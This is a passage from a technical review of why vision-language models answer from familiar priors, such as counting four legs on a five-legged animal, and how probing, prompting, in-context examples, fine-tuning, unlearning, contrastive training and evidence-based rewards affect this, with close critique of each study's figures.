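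Vo and colleagues tested a small version of LLaVA-OneVision, with a language model of only half a billion parameters. They trained a classifier on the encoder's output for 5,598 pictures of mammals to tell four legs from five, and it was right on 95.3% of new pictures. The full model was right on 49.7%, no better than guessing, and it answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals. A classifier trained on the last layer of the language model still reached 89.1%, so that layer still contained the information even though it did not determine the model's answer.

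Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides what the encoder detects, but two details weaken this conclusion. First, an image editor added the fifth leg to pictures of four-legged animals, so the classifier may have learned to detect traces of editing. Second, when the researchers replaced the animals with plain rectangles, which do not usually come in fours, the full model scored only 65.5%. Part of its failure with animals is therefore probably due to poor counting in general. The rectangle test does support the claim that the encoder detects the difference, since a classifier could tell four from five in the encoder's output 99.4% of the time.

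### From the middle layers to the answer

In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) tracked the count through the layers of the language model. They used 197 of Vo and colleagues' image pairs, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich edited to have three. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the normal pictures and 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of the 138 pairs where it got the normal picture right, it gave the same answer for the edited picture.

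At every layer, the researchers trained a small network, called a probe, to predict a count from 1 to 9 from the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. In 49.8% of the errors where the model had answered with the familiar count, a reliable probe at some middle layer gave the true count a probability above one half. The figure was 62.5% for the 7B version of the model. Later layers then favoured the familiar count.

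So in roughly half of the errors, the evidence was present inside the model but later processing overrode it. In the rest, the evidence may have been missing, or present in a form that the probe could not detect. The estimate for the first group may be somewhat high, because an error was counted in that group if a probe succeeded at any one of many layers.

A probe shows that information is present, but the model may never use it. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran the 3B model on the normal ostrich and, at one layer, replaced its internal state at the last prompt token with the state from its run on the edited ostrich. They measured how far this moved the output toward the edited count, using the logit (the raw score that the model turns into a probability) of the edited count minus the logit of the familiar one.

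Swapping states in the early and middle layers had little effect. The shift was only 0.067 at the input to layer 27. It jumped to 0.227 after that layer's attention step, in which the last token draws on information from the other tokens, and reached 0.301 at the final layer. The researchers conclude that evidence about the count begins to influence the answer only in the late layers.

An early swap could also look weak because it changes the state at only one token. The image tokens still encode two legs, and later layers can use them to undo the change. The result at the final layer is easier to interpret, because a swap there gives the same output as running the edited picture from the start. A shift of 0.301 multiplies the odds of the edited count over the familiar one by about 1.35. On average, then, adding a third leg to the ostrich had a very small effect on the answer, which is consistent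 with the 131 unchanged answers.

Zhou and colleagues also blurred the pictures from twelve standard benchmarks in seven steps, until the outlines of objects disappeared. Between 29% and 48% of answers, depending on the model, stayed the same at every step. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "hay" when asked what some cows were eating, although the benchmark's answer was grains. As the blur increased, the answer stayed the same, but the reason the model gave changed from what was in the picture to the familiar link between cows and hay. Relying on that link is similar to the shortcuts in SpuriVerse.

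An unchanged answer does not always indicate an error. On RePOPE, a test of whether objects are present in an image, about half the answers stayed the same under the strongest blur, and 93.3% of those were correct. A model that sensibly says "no" whenever it cannot see the object would produce much the same result.

### Asking the model to look more carefully

Telling a model to rely on the evidence might help if that evidence is often present. Vo and colleagues told five leading models of 2025 to assume nothing from prior knowledge and answer only from what was visible. Average accuracy on the altered pictures rose by 1.9 points, from 17.05%. Asking the models to double-check their answers added 2.7 points.

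*CounterCount* reports similar results for newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Its 554 pairs mostly involve small counts, and people answered 97.5% of the questions about edited pictures correctly. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones, and about three quarters of their errors on edited pictures gave the usual count. The paper also tests four remedies.

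| Remedy | Models tested | Average gain on edited pictures, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that some images are altered and counts may be unrealistic | 16 | 4.3 |
| Blurring everything except the parts to be counted | 16 | 4.3 |
| Letting the model reason before answering | 4 | 3.8 |
| Boosting attention to the parts to be counted | 14 | 3.3 |

Each remedy recovered about a tenth or less of the 48-point difference between models and people. Boosting attention is less practical than the table suggests, because someone must first mark the relevant parts of the image. Its 3.3-point gain is also an upper estimate for the settings tried, because the researchers chose the best of twelve for each model. The method increases the weight that the language model gives to image tokens it already has, so the gain is some evidence that the models had more information about the count than they used.

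*CounterCount* also replaced the subject's name in the question with a more general word, such as "parrot" with "animal", but accuracy hardly changed. The expectation therefore seems to arise when the model recognises the parrot in the picture, whatever the question calls it. This helps explain why rewording the question achieves so little.

Longer reasoning also has a limited effect. Among the reasoning models in Vo and colleagues' study, accuracy rose to about 40% as the number of reasoning tokens increased, then fell as it increased further. The researchers attribute the decline to overthinking, but it may instead occur because models write more about harder pictures. When o4-mini had tools for cropping and enlarging images, it used them on only 30% of the questions, and its accuracy rose by 1.9 points.

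### Solved examples in the prompt

Examples can convey what an instruction leaves vague. In-context learning puts several solved questions in the prompt before the real one, without changing the model's weights. Wang and colleagues gave models up to 32 such examples, each with a picture, a question and the correct answer. Where possible, half of the examples showed ordinary pictures and half showed the counterfactual pictures described earlier. A prompt for the three-legged peacock might include pictures of a five-legged dog and a two-legged parrot.

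The table shows how 16 examples changed the accuracy of two Qwen3-VL models, in percentage points. "Real" is the researchers' name for the pictures in which the usual answer is correct.

| Task | 32B, counterfactual | 32B, real | 235B, counterfactual | 235B, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | +32.6 | −7.0 | +29.4 | −6.3 |
| Colour of an animal | +15.3 | −3.8 | +18.9 | +2.3 |
| Shape of a traffic sign | +12.3 | 0.0 | +15.6 | +0.2 |
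| Direction an object faces | +21.0 | −0.5 | +39.8 | +3.0 |
| Spatial relation | +5.2 | −0.2 | +12.3 | +2.9 |
| All tasks | +15.1 | −1.6 | +27.2 | +2.9 |

These gains are far larger than those from warnings, though the models and pictures differ. The 4B and 8B models gained less, and the 8B model got worse at judging direction in counterfactual pictures. Shuffling the answers in the examples made little difference to small models, which suggests that they hardly used the examples' content. Models of about 30 billion parameters from four other families also improved, by 11 to 30 points on real and counterfactual pictures combined.

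Wang and colleagues argue that the large models could already read the right answer from the picture. Sixteen examples change no weights and are very unlikely to teach a network to perceive legs. If the models answer correctly once given the examples, something must have been suppressing the right answer before, and the researchers identify this as the prior.

They add that if the examples had taught only the format of the answer, accuracy should have improved about equally on real and counterfactual pictures. Accuracy on the real pictures was already near its maximum and could not have risen by 27 points, which weakens this comparison. But that high starting accuracy also shows that the models had little left to learn about the format.

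The models might instead have learned from the examples that unusual answers are common in this test. The losses on counting fit this explanation, since a model biased toward unusual leg counts will sometimes report them for normal animals. But it cannot be the whole explanation for the 235B model, which gained 27 points on counterfactual pictures and lost nothing overall on real ones. To do that, the model had to use the pictures themselves to distinguish the two kinds.

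In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues used a tool that translates image tokens into approximate words, then blocked the tokens inside the model that supported the usual answer, such as those that translated to "peacock". With no examples in the prompt, this raised Qwen3-VL 32B's counting accuracy by 14.2 points and took Gemma-4 31B, an open Google model, from 40.9% to 58.8%. Blocking the same number of random tokens helped less on all five tasks. The method leaves the picture unchanged but, like removing the umbrella from a picture, it depends on knowing which part is misleading.

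### What examples cannot supply

The examples helped less with animals that had four or five legs than with those that had fewer. To see why, Wang and colleagues tested counting on 450 pictures, each showing 8 to 16 plain shapes. No prior favours a particular number of shapes, so the only difficulty is counting them. The examples did not reliably help, and they reduced accuracy for 10 and 15 shapes. A model that lacks an ability must gain it another way, such as through further training.

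Vo and colleagues' results also limit the inference. They gave two models one example of a four-legged animal and one of a five-legged animal. In a stronger version, they added a hint that the animal they were asking about had an unusual number of legs.

| Prompt | o4-mini, correct | o4-mini, usual count | GPT-4.1, correct | GPT-4.1, usual count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.2% | 97.3% | 9.5% | 79.7% |
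| Two examples | 1.8% | 80.5% | 25.3% | 70.7% |
| Two examples, labels described as verified, and the hint | 8.3% | 13.0% | 60.8% | 30.4% |

GPT-4.1 behaved much as Wang and colleagues would predict, but the reasoning model o4-mini did not, and its replies sometimes disputed the labels in the examples. In o4-mini's last row, the hint nearly stopped it from giving the usual count, but only 8.3% of its answers were right and about 79% were wrong in some other way. It still usually failed to count the legs correctly after setting the prior aside. A low score caused by a prior can therefore hide a second weakness that appears only after the first is corrected.

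Including 16 or 32 example pictures also takes up much of the prompt and slows the model down. Someone must know the task in advance and have examples of it with correct answers, including unusual cases. A user who asks about the weather in a single photograph does not have such a set of examples.

Software can select the examples automatically from a large labelled collection. The standard method picks the pictures most similar to the one being asked about. For a sunny scene with an umbrella, these could well be pictures of umbrellas in the rain, all labelled "rainy", which would strengthen the shortcut. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieving Counterfactuals Improves Visual In-Context Learning*, use similar pictures for half of the examples and contrasting ones for the other half. To find the contrasting pictures, the model names the attributes that decide the answer, such as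 the pattern on a bird's belly, and writes a caption that changes one of them. A search then finds real pictures that match the caption.

With 32 examples in each case, this method raised the small Gemma3-4B's accuracy from the standard method's 65.4% to 72.0% on identifying birds, and from 26.7% to 31.3% on questions that require outside knowledge. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, neither result changed by more than 0.2 points. Xiong and colleagues used ordinary benchmarks, so the effect on the models' reliance on misleading cues is unknown. Their method also varies the attributes that the model identifies as decisive. A model that judges the weather by umbrellas might name the umbrella, and the search would then return scenes without one. Those would help only if some were sunny and others rainy, so that the labels varied with the sky.

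## Fine-tuning on counterfactual images and testing on unseen cues

A warning in the prompt corrected only some of the errors on SpuriVerse, and solved examples help only if somebody has already collected them for the task. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so the user does not have to anticipate the cue. But nobody can list every misleading cue for training, so fine-tuning would help little if a model learned only specific exceptions, such as that people sometimes carry umbrellas in sunshine. Yang and colleagues therefore trained models on some of SpuriVerse's 124 cues and tested them on the others.

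### The training sets

The researchers used two open models, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They randomly split the cues into training (70%), validation (10%) and test (20%) sets, and used the validation set to choose which version of the trained model to keep. An anchor and its ten cue-present images count as one type of cue and stay in the same set. For example, if the umbrella is in the test set, the training set contains neither the original umbrella photograph nor any of its generated versions. The researchers repeated the experiment with five random splits and averaged the scores.

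They compared four kinds of training set with no training at all. The counts below follow from the 70% share.

| Training set | Content | Examples | Different questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | Original photographs that GPT-4o had got wrong, with the right answers | about 87 | about 87 |
| Cue-present images | Ten generated pictures for each training cue | about 868 | about 87 |
| Ordinary questions | Random questions from the same four benchmarks | about 868 | about 868 |
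| Mix | The cue-present images and the ordinary questions together | about 1,736 | about 955 |

For every cue-present image, the answer that usually goes with the cue is wrong. In the umbrella example, the model gets a picture of someone holding an umbrella in sunshine, a question about the weather, and "sunny" as the right answer.

The researchers did not train on the cue-free images, which they had generated only to check that each cue was misleading. So although the training images were counterfactual, the models were never trained on matched pairs, such as the same sunny park with and without an umbrella. The cue-present set also had no scenes where the cue's usual answer was right, such as umbrellas in the rain.

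### The training procedure

The researchers trained the rank-16 adapters described earlier and compressed the frozen weights to 4 bits each. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, started at 2 × 10⁻⁴ and fell steadily after a few warm-up steps. Training ran for ten epochs, or passes through the training set, with eight examples per update. The researchers measured the model's error on the validation cues after each epoch and kept the version with the lowest error.

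With these settings, ten epochs take about 110 updates for the anchors and about 1,090 for the cue-present images. Each question in the cue-present set appears with ten different pictures, so a full run shows the model each question and its correct answer 100 times.

The experiment needed little compute. Training on the cue-present images took about three hours on a single Nvidia H100 processor and used about 12 gigabytes of memory, and training on the anchors took half an hour.

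### Results on new cues

The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over the five splits, with the standard deviation between splits. None of the test cues appeared in training.

| Training set | Anchors, Llama | Anchors, Qwen | Cue-present, Llama | Cue-present, Qwen | Ordinary, Llama | Ordinary, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 ± 6.5 | 35.2 ± 3.0 | 39.2 ± 3.3 | 41.9 ± 6.0 | 73.4 ± 3.4 | 81.2 ± 1.8 |
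| Anchors | 59.2 ± 7.8 | 45.6 ± 7.0 | 60.5 ± 3.0 | 45.1 ± 6.8 | 66.5 ± 3.7 | 81.4 ± 2.9 |
| Cue-present images | 80.0 ± 9.1 | 78.4 ± 3.2 | 79.1 ± 5.5 | 75.6 ± 6.2 | 56.8 ± 2.1 | 67.2 ± 3.7 |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8 ± 6.4 | 34.4 ± 4.1 | 51.4 ± 2.7 | 38.2 ± 7.0 | 71.2 ± 2.2 | 79.8 ± 2.4 |
| Mix | 71.2 ± 3.9 | 64.8 ± 6.4 | 68.9 ± 7.8 | 64.6 ± 9.5 | 64.7 ± 1.1 | 74.5 ± 2.6 |

Each split tests 25 anchors, so the anchor percentages are based on 125 answers per model. Qwen got 44 of them right without training, 57 after training on other anchors, and 98 after training on cue-present images. Llama got 52, 74 and 100 right, in the same order.

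The 125 test questions include repeats. If the researchers drew each split independently, about 84 of the 124 anchors appeared in at least one test set, some of them in several. With only 25 questions per test set, a model with a true accuracy of 80% would have scores with a standard deviation of about 8 points, even if training always worked equally well. Llama's standard deviation of 9.1 is therefore not evidence that its training was unstable.

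The improvement from cue-present images is much too large to be noise. Qwen's score on the anchors rises by 43 points, with a standard deviation of about 3 points both before and after training. Both models also end up nearly 40 points above the chance level of 40.7%, so they cannot have reached these scores by avoiding the tempting answer and guessing.

Training on the anchors had a much less certain effect on Qwen. Its 45.6% is close to chance, and its accuracy on cue-present images rose by only 3.2 points, less than the variation between splits. The warning in the prompt, which needs no training, left Qwen about 6 points higher on the anchors and 12 on the cue-present images. Llama gained more from the same kind of training, about 18 points on the anchors and 21 on the cue-present images.

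The anchor results are the most informative because the anchors are real photographs. Stable Diffusion generated every picture in the cue-present training set, yet both models improved at least about as much on photographs as on new generated pictures. If training had only adapted the models to Stable Diffusion's style, they would have improved mainly on the generated pictures.

### Which starting point to use

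On their project page, Yang and colleagues describe the improvement as a rise from 37.1% to 78.4%. But 37.1% is the preprint's score for Qwen-VL-Max, which they did not fine-tune. The model they did fine-tune rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, so the project page slightly understates the gain.

Llama's starting point is less clear. Without fine-tuning, it scored 41.6% on the anchors in this experiment and 25.3% in the main evaluation. The random choice of test anchors would typically shift an average over five splits by only a few points, so something else probably differed, such as the software or the method of extracting the answer letter. Yang and colleagues reported the same fine-tuning results in the preprint, then revised the main evaluation without changing this table. Llama's gain is large from either starting point, but comparing rows within the table is safer than comparing a fine-tuned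 model with the main evaluation.

### Whether the amount of training explains the gain

The cue-present set is ten times the size of the anchor set and produced ten times as many updates, so its advantage over the anchors could come from its size alone. Training on the ordinary questions controls for this because it uses the same settings and as many examples as the cue-present set, but the questions were not selected for a misleading cue.

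After training on ordinary questions, Qwen got 43 of the 125 anchors right, one fewer than before training, so extra training data alone does not explain its 54 additional correct answers. Llama improved from 52 to 61, a gain about a fifth as large as the one from training on cue-present images. On the cue-present test images, training on ordinary questions produced about 30% of Llama's gain.

A separate experiment suggests that Llama's improvement from ordinary questions may have little to do with vision. In *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same two models on 641 questions about everyday scenes, more than three quarters of them from A-OKVQA. They had filtered the questions to favour those that need several steps of reasoning and removed those that language models could answer without the picture. They then tested the models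 on SpuriVerse, first with the answer options in their original order and then with the options shuffled.

| Model | Original order, before | Original order, after | Shuffled, before | Shuffled, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43.4 | 38.5 | 37.5 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 39.6 | 50.2 | 39.8 | 40.2 |

Qwen again gained nothing. Llama gained more than 10 points with the options in their original order, close to the 12 points that Yang and colleagues found on cue-present images, but almost the whole gain disappeared when the order changed. A model that had become better at interpreting pictures would have kept most of the gain. It is more likely that Llama became more inclined to choose certain letters, which raises its score on SpuriVerse because, as Ye and colleagues found, more than 60% of the right answers are option B.

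The ordinary questions control for the amount of training data, but they come with photographs instead of generated pictures and include about ten times as many different questions as the cue-present set. The cue-free images would have been a closer control, because they have the same questions, right answers and generator as the cue-present images and lack only the cue. If training on them had also brought Qwen to 78%, the umbrellas in the training pictures would have contributed nothing.

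The researchers already had those images, and by their own timings, training both models on all five splits would have taken about 30 hours on one processor. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that training on SpuriVerse's generated questions improves accuracy on new ones, but not how much of the improvement depends on the misleading cue being in the picture.

### The loss on ordinary questions

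Training on cue-present images made both models worse at ordinary questions. Each model answered 1,250 of these over the five splits, and accuracy fell by 14.0 points for Qwen and 16.6 for Llama. Training on ordinary questions instead lowered accuracy by only 1.4 and 2.2 points respectively, so fine-tuning itself was not the main cause.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the models had relied on shortcuts to do well on ordinary questions, so penalising shortcuts lowered their accuracy. This is plausible, because cues usually appear alongside the right answer.

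But the researchers also propose that the models learned a general "meta-skill" of ignoring a dominant correlation and attending to the overall scene, and a loss this large fits that less well. A model that weighed the whole scene would still use the umbrella when nothing contradicted it. Either the models learned something cruder, such as rejecting whichever option first seems likely, or the training damaged other abilities, perhaps by repeating the same 87 questions so many times.

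Training on anchors did not reduce Qwen's accuracy on ordinary questions, which was 81.2% before and 81.4% afterwards, but the improvement on misleading questions was small and left Qwen close to chance. Llama gained more from the anchors but lost 7.0 points on ordinary questions. Across Llama's five results, higher accuracy on the anchors always came with lower accuracy on ordinary questions. Qwen's results follow nearly the same pattern, apart from differences of about a point among the conditions that changed it least.

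The mix was meant to reduce this trade-off by combining the same cue-present images with an equal number of ordinary questions. Compared with cue-present images alone, it recovered about half of the lost correct answers on ordinary questions, 91 of 175 for Qwen and 99 of 208 for Llama. However, Qwen lost 17 of its 54 additional correct answers on the anchors, and Llama lost 11 of 48. Llama's loss is within the variation between splits, but Qwen's is harder to attribute to that variation.

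After training on both kinds of question, each model was more accurate on misleading questions but less accurate on ordinary ones than a model without this training. In principle, a model could do well on both, since the picture contains the evidence for when to trust the cue. Training on both kinds should have taught the models to use that evidence. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often misleading pictures occur in use.

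### Changing the share of misleading examples

A further experiment varied the proportion of misleading material more gradually. Yang and colleagues reserved 20% of the cues for testing and used the other 99 for training. They kept the cue-present images for a chosen share of the training cues. For each remaining cue, they replaced these images with ten random questions from the benchmark that the cue's anchor came from. This kept the total amount of training material and the balance between the four benchmarks the same at every share.

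These are the approximate quantities at each share, before the researchers set aside one eighth of the examples for validation.

| Share of cues kept | Types of cue | Cue-present images | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 990 |
| 20% | 20 | 200 | 790 |
| 40% | 40 | 400 | 590 |
| 60% | 59 | 590 | 400 |
| 80% | 79 | 790 | 200 |
| 100% | 99 | 990 | 0 |

As the share of misleading pictures in the training set rose, both models became more accurate on unseen anchors and cue-present images but less accurate on ordinary questions. This trade-off therefore appears even when only some of the training pictures are misleading. The researchers conclude that training on more diverse cues can help models generalise to new ones.

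The design does not isolate the effect of cue diversity. Going from 20% to 100% adds about 80 types of cue, but it also adds about 790 cue-present images and removes every ordinary question. Any of these changes could raise accuracy on misleading questions. Removing the ordinary questions could do so by itself if the model learns from them that the obvious answer is usually right, and the results for the mix are consistent with that.

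The main experiment provides some evidence that diversity of cues is not enough. The anchors and the cue-present images cover the same 87 or so types of cue, but Qwen scored 45.6% after training on the anchors and 78.4% after training on the cue-present images, of which there are ten times as many. The number of images may not explain the whole gap, since the anchors are also more complex scenes than the generated pictures and are harder to learn from if some of their answer labels are doubtful.

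To separate the effect of cue diversity from that of image quantity, researchers could build two training sets with about 200 cue-present images each. One would have ten images for each of 20 cues, and the other would have two images for each of 99 cues. Adding the same 790 ordinary questions to both would keep the rest of the training data the same.

The answer would affect how to budget for such training. Another picture of a known cue is cheap to generate and check, but finding a new type of cue requires people to review many suspected cases.

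The published procedure also has a small inconsistency. The researchers say they made every split by cue type, but in this experiment they pool the training and validation examples and then divide them at random. Images with the same cue can therefore be in both sets, so the researchers may have kept the model version that did best on familiar cues. This does not affect the test cues, which they set aside first.

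### What "unseen" means here

An unseen cue in SpuriVerse is one with no example in the training set. A test question may still have much else in common with the cue-present images a model was trained on.

| | Test anchors | Test cue-present images |
|---|---|---|
| Particular cue | New | New |
| Broad category of cue | Mostly familiar | Mostly familiar |
| Source of the questions | Same four benchmarks | Same four benchmarks |
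| Format and wording of the prompt | Same | Same |
| Origin of the pictures | Photographs, unlike the training pictures | Same image generator |
| Rule for selecting questions | Same | Same |

The test cues fall into broad categories the model has already seen in training because the researchers split the cues at random. For example, visual predominance accounts for 46 of the 124 anchors, and a typical split puts about 32 of them in training and 9 in the test set. From those 32, a model could learn to find the person the question is about instead of describing the most prominent one. That skill would be useful and would carry over to photographs the model had not trained on, but it would not show that the model had become less likely to infer skiing from ski poles.

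A stricter test would leave a whole category of cue out of training. Researchers could train on co-occurring objects and contextual cues, then test on visual predominance, or the other way round. Accuracy by category after fine-tuning would also help, but Yang and colleagues report it only for models without this training. It is therefore unclear whether the models improved on all kinds of cue or mainly on the largest category, and it is debatable whether that category counts as a spurious correlation.

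The same rule selected the training and test questions, so each has a tempting wrong option. A model could therefore learn to avoid tempting options in training and do better on the test without making better use of the picture. Random splits also preserve accidental regularities, including the excess of right answers at option B.

The results also cover only multiple-choice questions, since Yang and colleagues leave open-ended answers to future work. A model answering in its own words might name something associated with the cue that none of the four options mentions. A fine-tuned Qwen that picks "sunny" from a list could still mention rain when asked to describe the same photograph.

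## Other ways to train against misleading cues

Yang and colleagues' fine-tuning made models much more accurate on unseen cues but less accurate on ordinary questions. Other researchers have changed the training objective as well as the pictures. Some directly lower the probability of the wrong answer, while others train on the difference between two versions of a picture. None of them repeated Yang and colleagues' test on types of cue kept out of training, so it is unclear how far their gains would extend to new types.

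### Unlearning the link between cue and object

Unlearning is further training that makes a model less likely to produce something it has learned to produce. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to the link between an object and its usual surroundings. Its method, PURGE, sorts photographs by whether they show the object and the cue. For the object "boat" and the cue "water", photographs of a boat on land go into a "retain" set, and photographs of water without a boat go into a "forget" set.

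The researchers used the SpurLens search to find cues for the objects in COCO and selected about 8,000 examples for each set. Every question has the form "Is there a boat in the image?" They trained rank-8 adapters in the language model, along with the projector if the model had a separate one, and left the vision encoder frozen. The general loss is

L = L_retain + λ L_forget,

where λ, set to 1 in the experiments, controls the strength of forgetting. The simplest forget term is the log-probability of "yes" on water without a boat. Minimising it pushes that probability down, but a log-probability can fall without limit, so training may go on pushing until it damages the model. The researchers mostly got better results from negative preference optimization (NPO), which gives

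L = −E_retain[log P(yes)] + (2λ/β) E_forget[log(1 + (P(yes) / P₀(yes))^β)].

Here E is the average over a set, P is the probability from the model being trained, and P₀ is the probability from the original model.

- The retain term is the usual training loss. It falls as the model becomes more confident that the boat on land is a boat.
- The ratio P/P₀ compares the model's current tendency to report a boat in empty water with its original tendency. The ratio starts at 1, and training lowers it.
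- The logarithm of 1 plus the ratio gives the loss a floor. As the ratio approaches zero, the term approaches log 1, which is zero, and there is nothing more to gain.
- The constant β sets how soon the pressure eases. The push on log P(yes) is proportional to 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r is the ratio.

This push starts at 1, the same as in the simple version. With the researchers' β of 0.1, it is still 0.77 when "yes" has become a hundred times less likely, so NPO weakens the push only modestly here.

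In these sets, every training photograph with water lacks a boat, so a model could reduce the loss by learning that water means "no boat", which is the old shortcut in reverse. The researchers checked for this on all four combinations of object and cue. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training with NPO.

| Model | Object and cue | Object only | Cue only | Neither |
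|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 60 → 83 | 52 → 77 | 32 → 59 | 45 → 70 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70 → 87 | 65 → 80 | 46 → 63 | 58 → 75 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61 → 72 | 62 → 75 | 47 → 58 | 58 → 68 |

These photographs come from the same part of COCO as the training data, but training used only the "object only" and "cue only" groups. Accuracy rose for objects that appeared with their cue, so the models did not learn the reversed rule that a cue means the object is absent.

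But the effect of the cue hardly changed. Before training, LLaVA wrongly reported an absent object 13 points more often with the cue than without it, and afterwards 11 points more often. This gap stayed at 12 points for Qwen3-VL and went from 11 to 10 for Qwen3.5. The recognition gap changed by only about 2 points in each model. On these figures, the models became better at judging whether an object was there, with or without the cue, but depended on the cue about as much as before.

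The main result looks more favourable because it lacks this comparison. Before training, the model reported an object in 56% to 65% of pictures that showed the object's usual surroundings without the object, across three sets of such pictures. After training, the rate was 12% to 23%, depending on the pictures and on how the researchers had built the training set. They had sorted examples by cue, sorted them by the model's own errors, or cut objects out of their backgrounds. A model that had simply become more accurate overall would show the same kind of drop.

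### Doubts about the starting scores

The untrained models in the PURGE study did surprisingly badly. LLaVA-1.6-7B reported an absent object in 55% of the photographs with neither object nor cue. Hosseini and colleagues asked a model of the same name similar questions about COCO photographs, and it reported absent objects 2.7% of the time without the cue and 21.8% with it. For Qwen3.5-9B without the cue, the rates were 42% in the PURGE study and 0.3% in Hosseini's. The choice of photographs is unlikely to explain differences this large. The PURGE researchers may have used prompts that didn't suit the untrained models, or misread some of their answers. Training on 16,000 yes-or-no questions could have corrected either problem without changing how the models use cues.

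The same doubt applies to results on POPE, a test of whether models report objects that are not there, which uses the training question word for word. LLaVA's accuracy rose from 67.2% to 98.1% on the version that asks about randomly chosen absent objects. The adversarial version should be harder because it asks about absent objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. But before this training, LLaVA scored 77.6% on the adversarial version, 10 points higher than on the random one.

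Half of POPE's questions concern objects that are present, so the published scores also show how often the model reported absent ones. Before training, it reported about 20% of the random absent objects and none of the tempting ones, whereas a model misled by co-occurring objects would report more of the tempting ones. After training, it reported about 6% of the tempting ones. Its accuracy on the tempting version still rose to 93.0%, but this gain came from recognising more of the objects that were present (92%, up from 55%) rather than from resisting a cue.

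The untrained LLaVA's scores also conflict. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed objects and false reports, was 62.4 on POPE's random version and 95.1 on the object questions of AMBER, another hallucination test with the same question wording.

*MM-SpuBench* is a better test of transfer because it uses multiple choice. Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 73.8% to 88.7% on it, but three repeat training runs on half the data averaged 78.7% and differed by only 1 point. For the trained LLaVA, *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* reports 71.9% in one table and 78.3% in another. The higher figure matches the average from the half-data runs. LLaVA started at 59.7%, whereas the benchmark's creators reported 32.6% for LLaVA-1.6-7B. All of these comparisons show an improvement, but its size is uncertain.

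The results on captions are more convincing, since captioning differs most from the training task. In LLaVA's captions for COCO validation images, training reduced the share of mentioned objects that were not in the picture from 23.6% to 6.6%. On AMBER, its captions' coverage of the relevant content rose from 61.0% to 74.1%, so the improvement did not come from saying less.

The researchers also report that only 18 of 2,400 answers went from right to wrong on *MM-SpuBench*, 12 of 4,000 on POPE and 14 of 4,000 on AMBER. These benchmarks all test for hallucination or misleading cues, so without a general benchmark we cannot tell whether PURGE avoids the loss that Yang and colleagues found on ordinary questions. The COCO tests use new photographs, but training covered the same kinds of object and therefore many of the same cues.

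### Contrastive training on edited pairs

Contrastive training makes a model rate matching pictures and captions as more similar than mismatched ones. *CF-VLM* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) adds counterfactual pictures to this training. It measures the similarity S(I, T) between a picture I and a caption T as the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The total loss is a weighted sum of three objectives.

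**Alignment** trains the model on ordinary pictures. It raises each picture's similarity to its own caption relative to the other captions in the batch, and each caption's similarity to its own picture relative to the other pictures. This preserves what the model could already do.

**Scenario discrimination** uses counterfactuals in which both the picture and the caption have changed. For example, a red apple becomes a green one, captioned "a green apple". The loss averages max(0, S(I_cf, T_cf) − S(I, T) + m₁) over the altered pairs. It is zero only when the original pair outscores every altered pair by at least the margin m₁.

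**Fine-grained discrimination** keeps the original caption and changes one detail of the picture. The loss is max(0, max_j S(I_j, T) − S(I, T) + m₂), where the inner maximum picks the edited picture that scores highest with the original caption.

The fine-grained objective suits the umbrella problem. Suppose the caption is "a person with an umbrella on a sunny day" and the edit changes the weather from sun to rain. Both pictures contain the umbrella, so the model can lower the edited picture's score only by responding to the weather.

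Scenario discrimination is harder to justify. A picture of a green apple matches the caption "a green apple", yet training penalises the model for rating that match as highly as the one between the original picture and its caption. If the edits tend to make familiar scenes unusual, the model may learn that unusual scenes fit their descriptions less well, which would strengthen the kind of prior that leads models to miss a dog's fifth leg.

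Zhang and colleagues trained models on 8.6 million ordinary picture-caption pairs, each with one generated counterfactual. They mainly tested whether models could tell a correct description from one with a changed object, attribute or relation. The table gives average accuracy on three such benchmarks for Qwen-VL, an older model with 7 billion parameters.

| Training | ConMe | ARO | VL-Checklist |
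|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 79.9 | 86.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 82.6 | 86.8 | 87.9 |
| Fine-tuning with wrong captions | 84.1 | 87.5 | 88.4 |
| CF-VLM | 87.6 | 93.2 | 90.6 |

CF-VLM scored 2 to 6 points higher than training with wrong captions, which suggests that the edited pictures helped. But these benchmarks change the same kinds of detail as the training edits, such as an object's colour or its relation to another object. They contain no cue that competes with the right answer, so they don't test whether the model would still say "rainy" when it sees an umbrella in the sun.

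### Rewarding answers that depend on the right region

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. A common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If the reward depends only on correctness, a model that counts the four wheels on a car gets the same reward as one that answers "four" because cars usually have four wheels.

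*Evidence-RL* (2026) describes a reward that separates these cases. For each sampled answer y to question q, the method hides a region Ω of the image I by replacing its visual vectors with the average of neighbouring ones. It then measures how much less probable the answer becomes:

s(Ω) = log P(y | I, q) − log P(y | I without Ω, q).

The method does this for the region that should contain the evidence and for three other regions of the same area. It compares the results in a margin between −1 and 1:

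m = tanh[(s_evidence − mean of s_other) / (standard deviation of s_other + ε)],

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With R_ans as the score for correctness, the reward is

R = R_ans · g(m) + 0.1m, where g(m) = ½[1 + tanh(m / 0.2)].

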